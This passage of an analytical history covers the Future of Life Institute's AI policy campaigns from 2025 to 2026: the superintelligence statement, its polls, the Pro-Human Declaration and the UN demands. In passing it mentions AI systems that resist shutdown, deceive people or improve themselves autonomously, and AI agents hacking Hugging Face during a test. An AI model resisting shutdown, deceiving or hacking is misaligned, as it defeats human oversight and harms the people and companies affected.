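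Jason Van Beek, who had advised John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, for 20 years, adapted the requests to a Republican administration. He put the moratorium under a heading about keeping the president from losing power to a runaway AI or a rival. Tegmark had argued that no government wants its own companies to build something that could overthrow it, and Van Beek addressed that argument to one president. He justified a ban on AI with superhuman powers of persuasion partly by citing Trump's order that AI should be free from "engineered social agendas". He also proposed a council of religious representatives, led jointly by the White House's science and faith offices. He reminded the administration that Elon Musk had funded FLI's first grants and still advised the institute.

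Under the more technical requests, every advanced system would need an off-switch that stops it automatically when it behaves dangerously and that only a person can reset. The most capable systems would also need a dead-man's switch, which normally means one that stops a machine unless somebody keeps signalling that it may continue. Van Beek also wanted export controls on the most dangerous models, including open-source releases, because publishing a model makes it available to America's adversaries. Large clusters of the chips that run such models would need regular licence renewals and would shut down outside approved areas. Aguirre wanted similar hardware to enforce his caps. FLI was therefore asking the administration, on national security grounds, for much of what it would take to enforce a compute cap, but not for the cap itself.

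In the submission, Van Beek wrote of "maintaining global dominance" and called responsible development an advantage "in the global race for AI supremacy". But five months earlier Tegmark had called the race to AGI suicidal, and Aguirre had just written that an AGI race would decide only "which nation superintelligence gets first". The positions are compatible if the United States races to build tools and holds back from AGI, but a White House official could easily have read the submission as support for going faster. None of the submission's six main headings concerned an agreement with China or any other country.

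The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) on 23 July under the title "Winning the Race". It opened with Trump's statement that the country must have "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (Ford, 2025) described the plan's three pillars as innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security.

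The plan came closest to FLI's requests on jobs and on government knowledge of AI. FLI had wanted the labour secretary to track job losses in each state, and the administration proposed a research hub to assess AI's effect on the labour market, according to Hujber, writing for the research-policy group SSTI. FLI had also wanted the government to understand the most advanced systems better, and *2025 AI Action Plan*, an entry in the AI policy database AGORA, lists evaluations and national security assessments among the plan's priorities. But the entry also lists support for open-source AI, while FLI wanted export controls to cover the most dangerous open models. The plan also did not meet FLI's request for tougher antitrust enforcement, if Public Knowledge's *President Trump's AI Action Plan Misses the Mark* is right that it "fails to address competition concerns".

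The two disagreed sharply on binding rules. Brad Carson of the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation said in Tech Policy Press' *Reactions to the Trump Administration's AI Action Plan* that the plan increased oversight "while maintaining a hands-off approach to hard and fast regulations". A moratorium and compulsory off-switches are such regulations. The administration also wanted to discourage some state laws. According to EPIC's *Trump's AI Action Plan Misses the Mark* (2025), the plan told agencies to limit AI funding for states whose rules might make the funding less effective, shortly after the Senate had voted 99 to 1 against a moratorium on state AI regulation.

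FLI nevertheless reacted mildly in public. Many people who worried about AI had expected the plan to ignore the risks altogether, and Transformer's *Trump's surprisingly OK AI Action Plan* included FLI's Michael Kleinman among those who approved of at least part of the plan.

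## The October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence

On 22 October 2025, three months after the White House published its plan for winning the AI race, the Future of Life Institute launched its *Statement on Superintelligence*. The Statement is 30 words long, plus a short preamble. It asks for a ban on superintelligence with no fixed end, whereas the 2023 pause letter had asked companies to stop for six months.

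### The wording

The signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" that stays in force at least until two conditions hold. Scientists must broadly agree that developers will build it "safely and controllably", and there must be "strong public buy-in".

Only governments can impose a prohibition, but FLI addressed the Statement to no one. Nolan (2025) took it as a request to the companies in the Fortune article *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’ call on AI labs*. The signatories also differed on how strong a measure "prohibition" meant. FLI's launch release, Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition on Superintelligence*, quotes Max Tegmark saying that experts "want to ban it" and Stuart Russell saying that it is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", just a proposal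 to require adequate safety measures. Russell's description covers the Statement's first condition, safety, but not its second, public support, because a superintelligence that met every safety requirement would still be illegal if the public did not want it.

"Development" covers building as well as selling, whereas FLI's 2023 letter to Congress had asked for licences only at deployment. The start of development is harder to identify. A company that trains a huge model to reach superintelligence is clearly developing it, but another might get there by improving its coding assistant every few months. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who signed the statement, wrote in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that he understood it to forbid any action with "a substantial chance of being the proximate cause" of superintelligence, while letting ordinary AI development continue.

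The preamble describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". FLI defined it more loosely elsewhere. Its launch release has "most cognitive tasks", and TIME reported the organisers' definition as surpassing human performance "on all useful tasks". A system that beat every human at 60% of cognitive tasks would be a superintelligence under the release's definition but not the preamble's.

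None of these definitions covers AGI that only matches a good professional. Tegmark in 2024 and Anthony Aguirre in early 2025 had wanted to hold back AGI as well, so the Statement is narrower than their proposals. Its prohibition is stricter, however, than the licence Aguirre had suggested for AGI. The preamble also keeps their distinction between superintelligence and AI tools, which it says "may bring unprecedented health and prosperity".

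### What the two conditions leave open

The ban is "not lifted before" both conditions are met, but the text does not require governments to lift it once they are.

The first condition is also stricter than it looks, because it requires scientists to agree that superintelligence *will* be built safely. They might agree that a safe method exists and still doubt that a company in a hurry would use it. The system must be controllable as well as safe. Aguirre had argued in 2023 that a system that always did good would sometimes refuse orders, and such a system would not meet the condition.

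FLI did not say who would judge whether there was a consensus, or which scientists would count. At Asilomar it had kept only principles that at least 90% of attendees supported. If AI researchers voted under that rule, slightly more than a tenth of them could keep the ban in place indefinitely. A simple majority would be easier to reach, but many leading researchers work for companies that want to build the technology.

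The requirement for public buy-in is similarly vague. The Statement does not specify whether the public means Americans or everyone, or whether a government would measure public opinion by poll, referendum or parliamentary vote. If one country's public supported developing superintelligence and another's did not, it is unclear whether the ban would end in the first country, in both or in neither.

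The text also names no enforcer, penalty or method of inspection. AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) reports that a month earlier, AI researchers and workers had used the UN General Assembly to call for an international agreement on "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026. Unlike FLI's, that call was addressed to governments and had a deadline. Aguirre nevertheless told TIME that meaningful change would need regulation and that "time is running out", because superintelligence could arrive in as little as one to two years.

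### The signatories

AFP counted more than 700 signatories at the launch, and Nolan counted more than 1,000. By that evening the Future of Life Institute (FLI) claimed over 15,000, and its next monthly newsletter, *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*, put the total at almost 65,000. A later count of 71,390 included 5,000 people who had signed the same petition through the campaign group Ekō. FLI's latest figure, posted some time after March 2026, is 134,015, more than four times the pause letter's total. FLI had trouble with false names on that letter and now confirms email addresses, filters out duplicates and has staff review the names.

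Several people signed both the pause letter and the superintelligence statement, including Russell, Yoshua Bengio, Steve Wozniak, Yuval Noah Harari and Daron Acemoglu. Geoffrey Hinton signed only the statement. FLI counted five Nobel laureates among the statement's signatories at launch and eight within weeks.

Support grew most outside science and technology. Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist, and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck signed, as did Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI "superintelligence"* (2025) described Bannon's support as a sign of growing unease about AI among Trump's ardent supporters. Turning Point USA, a conservative youth organisation, reported on the Statement without attacking it. Religious signatories included Paolo Benanti,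 who advises the Pope on AI, and the evangelical leaders Johnnie Moore and Walter Kim. Celebrity signatories, including Prince Harry and Meghan, Stephen Fry, Kate Bush and the rapper will.i.am, brought publicity that computer scientists could not.

The range of signatories mattered most in Washington, where Republicans held the White House and Congress. A Republican legislator could dismiss a letter from academics and Elon Musk's acquaintances more easily than one signed by Bannon and Beck. But few of the new signatories had anything to give up under a ban, since people such as Bannon and Prince Harry were not building superintelligence.

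Most of the people whose work the ban would have stopped did not sign the call. Harrison Dupré's *Hundreds of Power Players, From Steve Wozniak to Steve Bannon, Just Signed* lists Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft and the White House's AI adviser David Sacks among those who did not sign. Neither did Musk, the best-known signatory of the pause letter, who by then ran his own AI company. Altman and Amodei had both signed the one-sentence warning about extinction in 2023, which did not commit them to any action.

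No head of a leading American laboratory signed, but some researchers did. Leo Gao of OpenAI signed at the launch, and FLI later reported signatures from researchers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Gao's signature is stronger evidence of conviction than most, since Altman has called OpenAI a "superintelligence research company". The host of *Superintelligence*, a late-2025 podcast debate from The Cognitive Revolution, pointed out that the chief executive of the Chinese laboratory Zhipu AI had also signed, though one executive does not speak for China's industry or its government.

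### The poll

FLI released a poll with the Statement to show that the second condition was far from being met. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports that the firm surveyed 2,000 American adults by text message and online panel between 29 September and 5 October, and weighted the sample to match the population. It gives a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points.

Respondents read descriptions of two kinds of AI. "Expert-level AI" meant autonomous systems as good as skilled professionals at a wide range of tasks, and the description of "superhuman AI" was close to the Statement's definition of superintelligence. They read in the second description that supporters promise "enormous benefits", that critics warn of "extreme risks", and that many researchers think the step from expert-level to superhuman AI could take months or even weeks.

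| How should development proceed? | Expert-level AI | Superhuman AI |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 17% | 30% |
| Only after confirmation that it is safe and controllable | 40% | 34% |
| Views the pollster called "ambiguous" | 22% | 16% |
| Through normal business processes | 12% | 11% |
| As quickly as possible | 5% | 5% |
| Remainder | 4% | 4% |

(The 34%, 12% and 11% come from subtracting published figures from published totals.)

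The main result was that 64% opposed building superhuman AI under present conditions. TIME and Nolan both reported that these people wanted to wait until it was provably safe, but nearly half of them wanted it never built. The result is therefore decent evidence that people support a ban now, but weaker evidence that they support FLI's terms for ending one. If scientists did reach a consensus, the 30% who said "never" might not change their minds, which would leave support for building it at 70% or less. FLI has not said whether that would count as "strong".

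In the launch release, Tegmark claimed that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", which goes well beyond the data. He counted everyone except the 5% who chose "as quickly as possible". His 95% includes the 11% who were happy to leave superhuman AI to normal business, which is arguably what the companies were already doing, and the 20% who had an ambiguous view or none.

A campaign group has an interest in the results of a poll it releases and can influence them through the questions. This survey asked about benefits as well as dangers, and 67% thought that solving major scientific problems was a good reason to build superhuman AI, about as many as the 66% who thought possible extinction was a good reason not to. The survey is weaker where it asked people to rate several policies one at a time. Among people who work in AI, heavily regulated development was the most popular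 approach, yet 52% also supported unrestricted development, so some must have approved of both. The 73% of all respondents who backed "slow, heavily regulated" development, and the 64% who backed an immediate pause, may likewise include people who would have agreed to many other policies.

FLI also stressed that better-informed people were more cautious. Among people who scored high on a test of what AI can already do, 72% opposed building superhuman AI under present conditions, compared with 49% of low scorers. But the test gave points for knowing that AI can deceive people and act to avoid being shut down, so it partly measured whether someone had heard about the dangers. People who called themselves advanced or expert users were more favourable to the companies.

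Polls by other organizations found similar public concern about AI. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 69% thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI, and a Pew survey in which 59% had little or no confidence in companies to use it responsibly. Neither figure measures support for a ban. FLI believed its own survey was the first large public one on AGI and superintelligence, and encouraged independent researchers to conduct more.

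### Whether thirty words are enough

The best-known critic was Dean Ball, the main author of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, who had since joined the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. He called the Statement "counterproductive and silly". According to Marketing AI Institute's *AI Godfathers, Steve Bannon, and Prince Harry Agree on One Thing*, he argued that nobody can prove superintelligence safe without building it, so a ban that ends on proof of safety needs an approved place to build it, probably under a group of governments that already have armies and police. Ball considered this "the worst possible way to build superintelligence". He added that any real policy for carrying out the ban "would not feel nice to sign".

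Ball said he would not have objected if FLI had written "we shouldn't do this ever". He objected to the promise to lift the ban. This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who had signed the statement, because he assumed FLI had added the conditions to win over people like Ball. Ball's position is coherent because a conditional ban, unlike a permanent one, gives someone a reason to try to build superintelligence.

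How much this matters depends on whether safety research requires a finished superintelligence. When Tegmark debated Ball on the podcast, he compared AI to medicines, which companies must test in clinical trials before selling. That comparison supports Ball's argument, because a company has to make a drug before testing it, and the Statement would prohibit making a superintelligence. Nuclear reactors, which Tegmark had cited in 2024, are a better example for him because engineers can estimate the chance of a meltdown from the design, though nobody can yet do that for a superintelligence. Mowshowitz doubted that anyone could ever "prove" one safe, and thought the realistic aim was to reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

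The Statement's defenders mostly answered that Ball was criticising it for not being a bill. Scott Alexander, the blogger who had written about Asilomar, argued that people can first show that they share a value and then work out a plan. Tegmark gave the example of child labour, which reformers wanted to ban before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball replied that restrictions on child labour are far easier to put into practice. He was right, but Tegmark needed to show only that people can reasonably agree on an aim before they agree on the details.

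FLI's preamble supports this reading. The stated purpose is to create "common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence, wording that closely follows the preamble to the Center for AI Safety's 2023 *Statement on AI Risk*. Common knowledge, meaning that people know others share their view, was what the postdoc and his professor lacked in Alexander's Asilomar story. "The beliefs are already there," Aguirre told TIME. "What we don't have is people feeling free to state their beliefs out loud." A detailed text would have drawn fewer signatures, because every clause gives somebody a reason not to sign. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute signed the statement even though he said he would have written a different one.

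But a short statement also lets opponents fill in the details themselves. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the statement a "Stop AI" letter. Mowshowitz found this hard to reconcile with Krishnan's view that even AGI was not coming soon, because then a ban on superintelligence would stop almost nothing for years. Mowshowitz had seen the same thing happen to the pause letter. He refused to sign that letter but was at first glad it existed. He later decided he had been wrong to be glad, because opponents spent years using it to mock anyone who worried about advanced AI.

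Supporters also disagreed about how a prohibition would work. In the debate, Tegmark said that a law would not need to define superintelligence. Regulators would list the harms that society refuses to accept, and a company would have to satisfy independent experts that its system would not cause them. Ball answered that this was a licensing regime, not a ban, and Tegmark agreed that he had been inspired by the rules for other technologies. Under such a regime, one company could win approval for one system without a broad scientific consensus and without asking the public. The 134,015 signatures are good evidence that many people oppose building superintelligence now, but not that they support Tegmark's licences, Russell's safety requirements or any other particular law.

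A longer text would probably not have persuaded Ball. When the host asked for his estimate of the chance that AI leads to catastrophe, he said 0.01%. He later explained that he had made up the number on the spot because he did not consider the concept serious.

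## The 2026 Pro-Human Declaration and the demands that followed

The Pro-Human AI Declaration is a list of 33 principles that FLI published on 4 March 2026 with a coalition of unions, churches, conservative broadcasters and progressive groups. One principle repeats almost unchanged the October 2025 Statement's call to prohibit superintelligence. The others cover subjects that the 30-word Statement left out, such as liability, off-switches and chatbots for children. By September FLI was asking governments to require licences, impose criminal liability and halt recursive self-improvement, and its lists of demands no longer included a ban on superintelligence.

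### The meeting in New Orleans

The coalition wrote the declaration in several workshops and ratified it in New Orleans, according to Hardin (2026), in *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition*. FLI's copy of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* dates the meeting to 26–28 January, but Nguyen (2026), in *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance*, puts it in early January. About 90 people came to a Marriott hotel without knowing who else would be there. Those who spoke to Nguyen said Max Tegmark had invited them, in one case after a trial meeting in Manhattan. Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, could not attend but helped draft the declaration.

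FLI invited nobody from the AI industry. Emilia Javorsky, who runs FLI's futures programme, told Nguyen that this was "a very deliberate design choice", because she had seen corporate views take over other events through the companies' size and money. The heads of the leading laboratories had attended the 2017 Asilomar conference, where slightly more than a tenth of the attendees could block any principle.

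In New Orleans even the least popular position had 94% approval, so about five of the 90 guests objected. This is less impressive than it sounds because FLI had chosen people who, in Nguyen's words, were "fed up with Big Tech", whereas the Asilomar poll included many of the people the principles were meant to guide. But leaving the companies out also allowed a much stricter text.

Anthony Aguirre opened the meeting by asking for a declaration by the end of it, according to Richardson's blog post for the G20 Interfaith Forum, *Keep the Future Human*. (The post shares its title with Aguirre's 2025 paper.) He argued that companies had stopped building tools and begun a "race to replace" people. The guests then discussed whether AI would concentrate wealth and power, what it would do to human dignity, and whether people would keep their freedom and privacy. These topics correspond to the second,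 third and fourth parts of the declaration.

### What the declaration forbids

The first part, "Keeping Humans in Charge", contains most of the clauses on loss of control. The second opposes monopolies and government bailouts for AI companies. The third protects children and families, for example by requiring companies to test chatbots for their effect on suicidal thoughts before release. The fourth covers privacy and liberty and denies AI systems legal personhood. The fifth holds companies responsible for harm.

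The clause on superintelligence differs from the October 2025 Statement in two small ways that make the ban easier to end, though the changes may be accidental. The Statement required broad scientific consensus that superintelligence *will* be built safely and controllably, but the declaration requires consensus only that it *can* be. The new wording therefore lets scientists support lifting the ban even if they doubt that companies would use a known safe method. The declaration also replaces "not lifted before" with "until", which suggests that the ban would end once both conditions were met.

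Another clause forbids designing AI systems that can copy themselves, "autonomously self-improve", resist shutdown or control weapons of mass destruction. The clause sets no condition for lifting this ban, so on paper it is permanent and stricter than the ban on superintelligence. It is also hard to apply to shutdown resistance, because few developers would deliberately build a system that resists being switched off. The usual worry is that a system will resist without being designed to. A separate clause addresses this more directly by requiring an off-switch that lets operators stop a powerful system promptly.

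The declaration requires an independent review before anyone develops "highly autonomous" systems that are not obviously controllable. The reviewing body would have the power to prohibit these systems. This resembles the AGI licence that Aguirre proposed in 2025.

Under the declaration, executives would also face criminal penalties if their companies made banned products aimed at children or built AI that caused a catastrophe. Aguirre had wanted to hold executives personally liable for gross negligence, but the declaration leaves open whether a prosecutor would have to prove fault. The threat of prison may make an executive more careful than a fine paid by the company would, but it would do little to restrain one who believed the system was safe.

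In FLI's copy of the declaration, a line above the principles says that signatories agree with the "spirit" of the principles, so signing did not mean accepting every word.

### The 2017 and 2026 texts compared

Aguirre told Nguyen that FLI was not trying to redo the Asilomar principles. He said that his former colleagues now ran companies that were racing each other to AGI, and that the American government, the one body that could have restrained these companies, was backing them. FLI still reused several sentences from the 2017 principles.

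| Subject | Asilomar principles, 2017 | Pro-Human Declaration, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Human control | Humans choose "how and whether" to delegate decisions to AI, for goals that humans have chosen | The same words on delegation, after a new sentence: "Humanity must remain in control" |
| Shared prosperity | Share AI's economic prosperity broadly, to benefit all of humanity | Share its benefits and economic prosperity broadly |
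| Failure transparency | If AI causes harm, people should be able to find out why | They should be able to find out why and who is responsible |
| Liberty | Uses of personal data must not "unreasonably" curtail liberty | AI must not curtail liberty, speech, religious practice or association |
| Responsibility | Designers and builders have a stake in the moral implications of AI | Developers and deployers are legally liable; some executives face criminal penalties |
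| Self-improvement | Strict safety and control measures | Prohibited if autonomous |
| Superintelligence | Permitted in the service of widely shared ideals | Prohibited until there is scientific consensus and public support |

The 2017 sentence on failure transparency helped engineers learn from an accident. The Pro-Human Declaration adds the words "who is responsible", which would also help a court assign blame. It drops the word "unreasonably", which gave companies some leeway with personal data. The largest change is on self-improvement, where strict precautions would no longer be enough.

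FLI dropped some of the 2017 principles. The declaration has no clause on funding safety research, aligning AI with human values, or getting developers to cooperate with one another. Those principles were addressed to researchers, and FLI no longer expected researchers to solve the problem by agreement among themselves. The declaration also has no direct successor to the principle against an arms race in autonomous weapons. Joe Allen, a former correspondent for Steve Bannon's programme *War Room*, told Nguyen that the guests had quickly agreed that AI alone should not control such weapons, yet the declaration names only weapons of mass destruction.

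### What the new allies wanted

FLI's Ben Cumming told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that no other issue had people as different as Bannon, Beck, Ralph Nader and Bernie Sanders "fighting for the same thing". The newspaper added that the allies did not necessarily share the safety movement's most extreme fears.

Weingarten came to the coalition through her union's work on AI in classrooms. The union already had its own guardrails, which she found remarkably close to FLI's views. She also told Nguyen that a teachers' union can put only so much pressure on lawmakers by itself, but that lawmakers would be nervous if other unions, religious groups and some conservatives joined it. Alan Minsky of the Progressive Democrats of America was concerned about unequal wealth and the psychological effects of life online, and wanted basic protections to come before profits.

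Conservatives had other reasons. Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank, wanted AI to serve families and American workers. Hardin quotes him accusing Silicon Valley and the federal government of a "transhumanist project to supplant the human person". According to Richardson, religious communities worried about young people, jobs and a sense of powerlessness, and many felt unprepared to deal with AI.

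Each group could find its own concern in the declaration, and most of the 33 clauses deal with harms that do not require superintelligence. In 2023, critics of the pause letter accused FLI of ignoring such harms. The declaration addresses that criticism better than the letter did, but its breadth makes a signature harder to interpret. For example, a church that signed to protect children has also endorsed a ban on superintelligence, at least in spirit, perhaps without ever having thought much about it.

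The AFL-CIO Tech Institute, a technology body linked to the main American union federation, signed the declaration and published a separate statement. The statement endorsed the headings of the five parts and the "spirit" of the principles but did not mention specific clauses. It listed eight of the institute's own policies, including stronger collective bargaining, copyright protection and a say for workers in AI research. The institute described work as essential to human dignity and warned against treating AI adoption as inevitable. It also argued that the technology has limits and "does not supersede" the knowledge and experience that many jobs require.

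That last argument conflicts with FLI's case for a ban, which assumes that AI could outperform every worker. A union that doubts this has good reasons to fight layoffs and surveillance, but much less reason to support the ban. The AFL-CIO itself did not sign, and Nguyen had to correct her article, which had listed it as a signatory based on information from FLI.

Other members had reservations or drifted away. The Project Liberty Institute, which works on technology policy, signed but noted that the clauses on liability and competition "will need elaboration". Allen's group, Humans First, was nonpartisan when it signed. According to the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA*, the group held a cross-party meeting in a New York church hall in March and relaunched a month later as "grassroots conservatives" for an "America First AI policy".

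FLI's website later listed 908 individuals and 313 organisations. The number of organisations should be treated with some caution because the list includes a travel blog and a facilities company, and several names appear twice. One notable signatory is Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft, who had not signed the October 2025 Statement. The declaration contains nearly the same prohibition as the Statement, alongside 32 other principles.

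### The poll of likely voters

FLI published a poll with the declaration, as it had done with the Statement. The Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026) reports an online survey of 1,004 likely voters on 19 and 20 February. Tavern Research, which ran the survey, weighted the answers by gender, race, education, age and 2024 vote. It also gave less weight to people who failed attention checks, such as questions about politicians who do not exist.

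Respondents first chose between pairs of opposing statements. In the main pair, 80% preferred to keep humans in charge, with strong oversight and clear limits, and 10% preferred fast development with light rules. Keeping humans in charge was the choice of 89% of people who had voted for Kamala Harris and 73% of Trump voters. Respondents also rated principles from the declaration one at a time. On superintelligence, 69% agreed with a prohibition until there is scientific consensus and strong public support, 9% disagreed, and 22% did neither. The survey also found that 76% agreed with the ban on systems that self-replicate, self-improve or resist shutdown, and 77% agreed with criminal penalties for executives.

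The margin of error is 4.7 percentage points, about what a simple random sample of 435 people would have. For a simple random sample of 1,004, it would be about 3.1 points (1.96 × √(0.25 ÷ 1,004)). The difference probably comes from the weighting, which makes some respondents count for much more than others. Even so, the gap between 69% and 9% is far too large for sampling error to explain.

The questions are a bigger problem. The first statement in the main pair combined human control with child protection, privacy, limits on concentrated power and liability for companies. The second combined fast progress with avoiding heavy rules. A voter who cared only about safer chatbots for children would probably have chosen the first, and FLI would have counted that voter among the 80%. For the single principles, respondents saw only the proposal and no argument against it. FLI's October 2025 poll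 was fairer in this respect because it mentioned the "enormous benefits" that supporters of superhuman AI promise.

FLI also misreported some of its results. In the press release, Hardin put support for the most popular principle at 83%, but in FLI's report 85% agreed that humans should be able to understand, limit and override AI. The error makes little difference to the argument. A more important problem is that the report gives no figure for how many people would change their vote because of AI, which a senator would want to know.

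### FLI's reply to Anthropic in June

On 4 June Anthropic published a blog post in which Marina Favaro and Jack Clark warned that AI might soon improve itself without meaningful human involvement. According to Fortune (2026), they wrote that Anthropic's model Claude now produced more than 80% of the code the company adopted, and that the company's engineers shipped about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development* (2026) quotes them as saying it would be good "to have the option to slow or temporarily pause".

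These figures raise a problem for the declaration's clause on self-improvement. If Claude writes most of the code for its successor but engineers still choose the goals and approve the changes, the company can deny that the system improves itself "autonomously". By the time nobody could deny it, the engineers might be approving changes they no longer understood. To act earlier, a regulator would have to limit how much of the work AI may do, and the declaration sets no such limit.

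The Future of Life Institute's *Statement* (2026) of 8 June called Anthropic's post an "echo" of the 2023 pause letter. The comparison is generous to Anthropic, because the letter demanded an immediate pause and Anthropic wanted the option of pausing later. Aguirre warned of "a runaway to superintelligence", but he demanded nothing from governments and did not mention a prohibition. He welcomed the companies' recognition that a slowdown in "certain developmental pathways" was crucial, and offered to work with "anyone who agrees", although FLI had kept the same companies out of New Orleans four months earlier.

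### The Assembly and the November elections

FLI brought the coalition to Washington on 15 September for the Pro-Human Assembly. *Hit the brakes* (Stan, 2026) reported that several hundred people attended. *Scoop* (Curi, 2026) listed speakers including the Republican senator Marsha Blackburn, the Democratic congressman Greg Casar, an archbishop, union leaders and actors. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had left Anthropic over safety fears, and Megan Garcia, whose son died by suicide after using a chatbot, were also due to speak. Garcia told Curi that Congress should not accept "a bad AI law" in exchange for a good law on children's online safety.

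Senator Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon both demanded tougher restrictions but disagreed about almost everything else. Sanders wanted President Trump to negotiate a treaty with Xi Jinping that would pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, the two aims of a bill Sanders was preparing with Casar. Bannon thought Congress was too slow and called for executive action. Curi (2026) reported in *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* that Bannon also wanted to "quarantine" the whole AI industry from the Chinese Communist Party before addressing domestic rules.

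This is a serious split for FLI, because the case for holding back depends on China doing the same. Sanders's treaty would provide for that directly. Bannon's quarantine might slow China down, but it would give the two governments less reason to let each other carry out inspections. In that respect, his position was closer to the entente strategy that Tegmark had attacked in 2024 than to that of FLI, which had invited him. The Assembly attracted attention, and Senator Elizabeth Warren backed a pause on advanced AI the next day, though Stan does not say that the event persuaded her.

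On the same day, a separate body, the Pro-Human AI Coalition, announced its launch in Project Liberty's *50+ Leading Organizations Launch Coalition for Pro-Human AI* (2026). The coalition, which Aguirre co-founded, plans to coordinate policy, work with countries other than the United States and China, and design AI systems that are "safe, open, and fair". Its five areas of work do not include a ban on superintelligence.

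In November Michael Kleinman, FLI's head of US policy, claimed electoral success in a response to the Senate results titled *The pro-human movement is winning*. FLI had a stake in that reading because its advertising campaign, "Protect What's Human", had a budget of up to $8 million and began in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina, all of which elected a senator that month. As a charity, FLI could not endorse candidates. Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026) reports that FLI said it chose those states because people there were already feeling AI's economic impact.

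Senate results are weak evidence for Kleinman's claim, because voters choose senators for many reasons and FLI's poll had not measured how much AI mattered to them. The result of a contest that did centre on AI safety counts against the claim. Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman who later spoke at the Assembly, lost that congressional primary in June.

### The four demands during UN week

The UN General Assembly opened the week after FLI's event. On 24 September, Aguirre (2026) issued a *Statement* demanding that "every country" adopt four measures immediately. The last column below is based on FLI's own summary of the week.

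| FLI's demand | Closest clause in the March declaration | Closest position at the UN |
|---|---|---|
| Licences before development and again before release, for which companies must guarantee safety and control | Independent review before development, for highly autonomous systems | 22 countries, led by Finland and Norway: AI must stay under human control |
| Liability for companies, and criminal liability for executives if their systems cause "significant harm" | Legal liability; criminal penalties for catastrophic harm or banned child-targeted systems | None mentioned |
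| A halt to the most dangerous capabilities, especially recursive self-improvement | No systems designed to self-improve autonomously | UN secretary-general António Guterres: "responsible pacing" |
| Exclusion of companies that cannot meet basic safety requirements from a country's market | None | None mentioned |

The second demand is stricter than the March version, because many more accidents count as "significant" than as "catastrophic". The fourth is new and gives countries without an AI industry a role. Suppose the safety rules cost a company $2 billion a year. A country where it earns $100 million a year cannot make it comply, because leaving is cheaper, but a group of countries where it earns $5 billion probably can. But exclusion works poorly against recursive self-improvement, which happens inside a laboratory before there is anything to sell. A company could give up those markets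 and continue at home. To stop it, FLI would need the support of the company's home government, and Trump had rejected international control of AI two days before Aguirre's statement.

Most of what governments offered was weaker than FLI wanted. President Emmanuel Macron of France and President Alexander Stubb of Finland pressed for stronger controls. Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Clément Delangue, who runs the AI company Hugging Face, told the Security Council they favoured common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents. AI agents had hacked Hugging Face that summer during a test by OpenAI. Aguirre welcomed the calls for "pacing, coordination, and capacity-building" but wanted "practical solutions". FLI's headline that world leaders had called to "rein in superintelligence race" goes further than the events it listed, in none of which did a government call for a ban on superintelligence.

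On 28 September a group of heads of state called for control of the most advanced models. Brakel replied for FLI that their plans "absolutely must not" shield companies from liability. He wanted governments to press companies to limit recursive self-improvement "until the research to make it safe has been done", which the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, had also urged. Brakel's proposed limit could be lifted after that research without a test of public support, whereas the clause in the March declaration has no end.

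Neither Aguirre nor Brakel included a ban on superintelligence in his demands, but FLI had not abandoned it. The March declaration contains the ban alongside liability, review before development and the rule on self-improvement, so FLI had treated them as parts of one programme from the start. The September demands are best understood as steps towards the ban. A halt to recursive self-improvement would close what may be the fastest route to superintelligence. A licence that requires a guarantee of control would keep superintelligence illegal until someone could give that guarantee, and a government could introduce it without first persuading other countries to join a treaty.

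The four demands would not be an adequate replacement for the ban. Suppose a company's engineers designed a superintelligence themselves, without autonomous self-improvement, and convinced one national regulator that they could control it. The company would meet all four demands and could build the system, even if most scientists thought the regulator was wrong and most voters wanted the company to stop. The March declaration would not allow the company to build it in those circumstances.

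## From partner to opponent of the AI companies

FLI at first expected AI companies to restrain themselves. It hosted the leaders of DeepMind and OpenAI at Asilomar in 2017, and in 2023 it hoped they would voluntarily stop training their largest models, but none of them did. FLI later turned to measures for companies that will not restrain themselves, including licences and exclusion from markets, and by 2026 it wanted the law to make executives criminally liable. Relations had worsened by then, but neither side ever broke off ties completely.

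### The AI Safety Index

In December 2024 FLI began publicly grading the AI companies. Hardin (2024) announced the first AI Safety Index in *Major AI Companies Have ‘Significant Gaps’ in Safety Measures*. Outside experts assessed six developers in six categories, including current harms and existential safety. Max Tegmark had invited the experts, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index 2024* (2024). They concluded that without independent oversight companies could not resist "profit-driven incentives to cut corners on safety". The United Nations University reported that Anthropic received the highest grade, a C, and Meta the lowest, an F.

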